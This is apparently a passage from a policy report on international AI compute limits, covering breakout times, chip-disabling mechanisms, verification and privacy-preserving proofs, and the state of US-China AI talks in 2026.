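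Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, and say the parties could change their thresholds after the agreement took effect. Neither the United States nor China could realistically lower the limit over the other's objection, so if each reduction needed fresh consent, a government content to let the limit weaken could refuse. Under an automatic schedule, the limit would fall unless both agreed to stop it. The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran worked the same way to get around a veto.

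Even an automatic schedule needs continuing support. Companies would lose the right to run projects that had been legal a year earlier, and other members would have to change their laws to match. The gap between what developers could do and what they were allowed to do would grow every year. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the limit would keep getting deeper, so deterring cheating would take larger penalties.

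### Older units of account and the life of a chip

Soldiers, tanks and warheads have changed in value too. A headcount understated the value of Seeckt's long-serving soldiers, because each could train others. The CFE Treaty counted old and new tanks equally. The Korean armistice's replacement rule was meant to prevent improvements, but it became harder to accept as weapons aged.

These changes were slower, although multiple warheads were a partial exception, raising the number of targets that American missile launchers could hit about sixfold during the 1970s. Algorithmic progress of three times a year produces a gain of about that size every 20 months. An army also has to buy new tanks or missiles to improve them, which rivals can see, whereas a better algorithm can make installed chips more useful overnight without changing anything about the building.

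An advantage of limiting compute is that few factories can make the chips. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so production is unlikely to spread suddenly. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today. As the limit falls, simpler chips might be enough to break it, which would make a secret factory more feasible. They still expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

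Chips also wear out, but better methods can more than make up for the losses. If 20% of a hidden stock fails each year and methods become three times as efficient, the stock can do 2.4 times as much work each year as the year before. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the progress. At the 20% failure rate, the 41% of chips that survive after four years could do as much work as 33 times the original number could have done with the original methods, so a hidden cluster could be most dangerous shortly before it stops working.

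## Responding to a breach of a compute limit, and where governments stand in 2026

A government could openly break a compute limit. It could declare all its chips, cooperate for years and then halt inspections, as Russia did in 2022 and Iran did in 2025. It would still have the chips and could use them immediately.

### Breakout with the chips in place

A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 29. Failed attempts and testing would add to these times. The owner would also need its code and data ready, but it could prepare both while the inspectors were still there, unless the agreement also restricted research. Whether three days of training would produce anything dangerous depends on how much methods had improved since the parties set the limit.

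Armies take much longer to build. Foch's plan gave each German conscript a year of training, and the secret programme of 1928 set out to equip 16 divisions by 1932. Under the 2015 limits, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but by 2023 it would have needed only about 12 days.

Other governments need time to respond. The table shows how much computing the same site could do during each of four procedures, two from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and two that governments have used against Iran.

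| Procedure | Time it takes | FLOP the site could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors travel from an international airport to a chip site (draft's example) | Up to 12 hours | 1.7×10^24 |
| UN sanctions on Iran return after a complaint | 30 days | 10^26 |
| Parties update their chip registers (draft) | Up to 90 days | 3.1×10^26 |
| IAEA board finds Iran non-compliant (June 2025), then reports it to the Security Council (September 2026) | 15 months | 1.6×10^27 |

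Even the shortest of these is long enough for the site to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The fourteen months without inspections between the two START treaties did little harm, because neither side could have built many missiles in that time. In fourteen months, this one site could exceed every training limit proposed in 2025.

### Removing chips or restricting their use

Breakout time has two parts, the time D that the owner needs to get its chips working on a forbidden run and the time they then take to finish it:

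B = D + C / (n × r)

A rule that a data centre may only run existing models leaves the number of chips n and their speed r unchanged. D is then the time it takes to load different software. Removing chips reduces n, but inspectors would have to remove nearly all of them to make much difference. Removing half would lengthen a training run of 10^25 operations from three days to six. For the run to take a year, the owner could keep only about 800 of its 100,000 chips.

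If the chips stay on site but don't work, breakout time depends mainly on D. Switching off the power might add a few hours. Removing a part that the owner can't make would add the time needed to get a replacement. Albright's dispute with the Obama administration was also about how long it takes to restore disabled equipment, since he thought Iran could quickly reinstall the centrifuges it had put in storage.

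Leaving chips in place gives governments very little time to enforce the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout may be too fast. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that supply them. They chose the weaker arrangement because they want people to keep using today's AI models, and they are optimistic that good verification and firm political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

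Their plan would move chips into fewer, larger sites. They point out that other countries can more easily watch and disable such sites, which should discourage a breakout. But a government that expelled the inspectors would also have its chips already assembled and connected.

### A model cannot be surrendered like a missile

A government that deleted a forbidden AI model in front of inspectors would prove very little, because it might have kept a copy. By contrast, the 72 missiles that Iraq destroyed in front of inspectors in March 2003 could not be used again. Inspectors can't count copies of a file as UNSCOM counted Scuds, and they have no supplier's records to check against. If the owner had published the model, even an honest government could not remove every copy.

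Copying also makes deterrence harder. The earlier calculation assumed that a cheater who was caught lost the gain from cheating, G, so the penalty C had to satisfy pC > (1 − p)G, where p is the chance of detection. With a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of about 11% of the gain was enough. If the cheater keeps the model even when caught, the condition becomes pC > G, and the penalty must exceed about 111% of the gain.

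Governments therefore have to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes. Once a run has finished, they would have to control the chips that can run the model as well as those that can train another, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

### From withholding chips to using force

The mildest material response is to stop selling the violator new chips. This would mainly limit how much the violator could build later, and would not prevent a three-day run on the chips it already had. If 20% of those chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, after three years the site would still finish a 10^25 run in under six days.

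Withholding chips is also a weak threat against a country that already can't buy the best ones. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. The United States had a similar problem with Iran after 2018, because it had already imposed its heaviest sanctions while Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

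Remote disabling could work fast enough. A manufacturer could design a chip to stop unless it regularly received a coded permission from the inspectors. The length of each permission would determine how much a violator could do before the chips stopped. With a 30-day permission, the owner of 100,000 H100s would have just enough time to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. To prevent a run of 10^25 FLOP, permissions would have to expire in less than three days.

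Nobody has shown that such a lock would survive in the hands of a hostile government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that suitable security mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. The estimate is based on a government that tries to defeat the mechanism secretly and fears being caught. A government that has openly expelled inspectors has less to fear and can take the chips apart. Governments would also hesitate to install a switch that a rival might use in a crisis, or to let essential services depend on permission that must be renewed every three days.

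Shutting down a site is simple when its government cooperates. If a company in the United States started a forbidden run, American officials could order the company to stop or could cut off its power. Under the draft, a government that finds such a run must halt and report it, and the run can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. But if the government itself is responsible for the run, nobody at the site has the authority to stop it.

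Sanctions work too slowly to interrupt a training run, so they can only deter one or punish it. They would be least likely to deter a government that expected the model to give it a lasting military advantage, because it might accept almost any loss of trade in return.

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then let countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They think countries could usually shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, though many are near cities. Bombing the power supply could stop a run at a known site but would leave copies elsewhere intact, and the attacks on Iran show that it may also end whatever inspection remains. If the United States or China were the violator, the other would be threatening a nuclear power, which makes the threat much harder to believe.

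### Who would decide

The draft's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus for any new action. It would set policy, approve challenge inspections and appoint the director-general of the technical body. Article III's wording would apparently let either country block a challenge inspection of itself.

If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could change the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so accusers would not have to argue about intentions, as they did at length in the cases of Germany and Iran.

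Under the draft, disagreements go to a dispute procedure before countries resort to "Protective Actions", the measures meant for a party that persists in a violation. The two leading members would also keep verifying and enforcing the agreement separately, so in practice, if one of them broke out of the agreement, the other would decide alone how to respond. This arrangement resembles the American and Soviet treaties much more than the IAEA.

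Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that anomalies in monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. They examined an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, and report that states tend not to demand a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected state. The proposed monitoring network would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteered.

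They would give this work to a new organisation with its own inspectors. In 95% of the bilateral mechanisms in the database, the two countries inspect each other, but hundreds of countries would struggle to coordinate mutual inspections. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. Hiring could be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

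Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify how sensitive the triggers should be. Suppose the network monitors 5,000 sites, one of which is in breach, and each month it flags 90% of violators and 1% of compliant sites. It would trigger about 51 inspections a month, and only about one in 57 would find a breach. Governments might soon refuse to admit inspectors who kept finding nothing, but a less sensitive trigger would miss more violations. An automatic trigger also determines only whether to inspect. Governments would still have to agree on how to respond to the findings, which was the harder problem in Germany and Iran.

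### Better monitoring and the demand for more

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks that better monitoring can itself make agreement harder. His paper *Proving the Negative* (2026) begins with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. He then imagines a US-China agreement that would ban large training runs unless the country declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting either, so it would be less demanding than a cap.

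To check a declared run, monitors might want data on the number of chips, their connections, network traffic and how heavily the owner uses the chips. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A rival could combine even simple compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and scientific papers to infer the timing of a site's experiments. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

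According to Daley, a government that fears this will supply less data. The other side is then less certain, and opponents of the agreement on that side can use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the original fear. He takes his political evidence from political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

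In terms of Coe and Vaynman's theory, Daley argues that better analysis reduces the monitoring inspectors need but increases what a rival learns from each piece of data. If it halves the data needed and triples what each piece reveals, the inspected side's exposure rises by half. If it halves the data but raises what each piece reveals by only 50%, exposure falls by a quarter. Daley offers no measurements that would show which outcome is more likely for AI.

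The history Daley starts from also gives some evidence against him. As detection improved, the United States asked for fewer inspections, so better instruments did help, although not enough. He is more convincing about data centres that do both commercial and secret work, because the signals that show compliance come from the same machines that hold the secrets. By contrast, a seismometer in another country could detect explosions without revealing much about Soviet factories or missiles.

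He thinks governments can slow this cycle but not end it. He recommends testing possible monitoring systems jointly before negotiators commit to positions, as an international group of seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so he wants short rounds of testing that could start unofficially. He also wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as tighter inspection or loss of market access.

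### Proofs that reveal little

Cryptography offers a partial answer to Daley. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can show another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to prove that a declared run stayed below 10^25 FLOP while keeping its code and data secret. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* proposes a purpose-built machine that would have access to the training data and saved copies of a model, but would disclose only whether a claim about them was true. The paper argues that an owner would then have no legitimate reason to refuse a check, so it treats refusal as grounds for suspicion.

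That inference is too strong for governments. An honest government might refuse because it suspected that a rival had tampered with the machine, or because the check would reveal that a secret site existed. It would also have to believe the claim about what the machine discloses, so Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap to let each side check what left it.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a thousand answers could reveal up to a thousand bits, and their timing might reveal more, such as when a laboratory starts and finishes its runs. Daley would therefore test what leaks when monitors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data. He says recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole agreement that a hostile government is trying to exploit.

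Proofs about declared chips don't cover undeclared ones. As Daley points out, proofs also can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence. Privacy methods are most useful for answering the objection that monitoring enables espionage. If they work, an honest government has less reason to refuse monitoring, and one that simply doesn't want a limit will find it harder to use secrecy as an excuse.

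### Halt, pacing or preparation

Researchers who have proposed compute limits disagree about what governments should do with them. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a shorter pause might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. They would lift the restrictions only after the field had solved such problems reliably for years. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China halt without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. They acknowledge that their plan would delay benefits, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse.

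Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want verified pacing, meaning slower development checked through audited compute reports. This would be easier to reverse than a halt and would do less harm if the danger turned out to be small. But it would leave more chips running and more researchers at work, so a company or country that abandoned the arrangement could speed up again quickly.

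The technology-policy researchers Tim Fist and Saif Khan want governments to prepare the means to slow AI development, but they doubt that doing so would clearly do more good than harm. Preparing makes sense even with that doubt, because if secure chip mechanisms take two to five years to develop, a government that waits until it is sure of the danger will not have them in time. But a government that has the mechanisms may still be unwilling to use them, and a rival may see preparations for a slowdown as preparations to control the rival's own chips.

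Both governments resist limits on development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's term for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He softened this slightly afterwards, saying he was open to "reasonable" rules but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026).

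Xi has spoken more favourably of international rules, but he too wants AI to spread. In July he promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries develop their own. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on compute.

Daley's analysis suggests why the American position may be hard to change. He argues that two rivals can both benefit from warning each other when neither expects a lead to last. A country that expects its lead to be decisive would give some of it away by warning its rival. Bessent told CNBC after the summit that the United States was ahead and must stay there, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

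American politicians disagree on this. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called that month for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, found the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI.

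Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two presidents agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement mentioned exchanging views, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

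An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) concludes that none of these measures is arms control, because they restrain neither country and have no verification or enforcement. It compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such arrangements are voluntary and easy to abandon, but they can prevent an accident from becoming a war. Either country could also use a channel for incidents to first ask about a suspicious training run, if both sides treated such a run as an incident.

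On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help under a future compute limit, because officials would need an agreed way to tell whether models trained below it were becoming dangerous. But the exchanges Bessent described would not give either country access to the other's models.

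The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the chip dispute as unresolved.

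Bessent announced one new understanding from Shenzhen. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's more general account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

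The understanding restricts a use of AI but sets no number, so it is not a cap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both still have to decide what counts as a major military action. Monitoring would be very hard because an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer chose the target.

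Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Those talks have proved durable. A working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), although the two militaries were making slow progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents.

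In early December, Trump and Xi were preparing to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their governments had publicly agreed to talk about AI, report incidents and keep humans in military decisions, but they had not agreed to limit compute, declare chips or admit inspectors.
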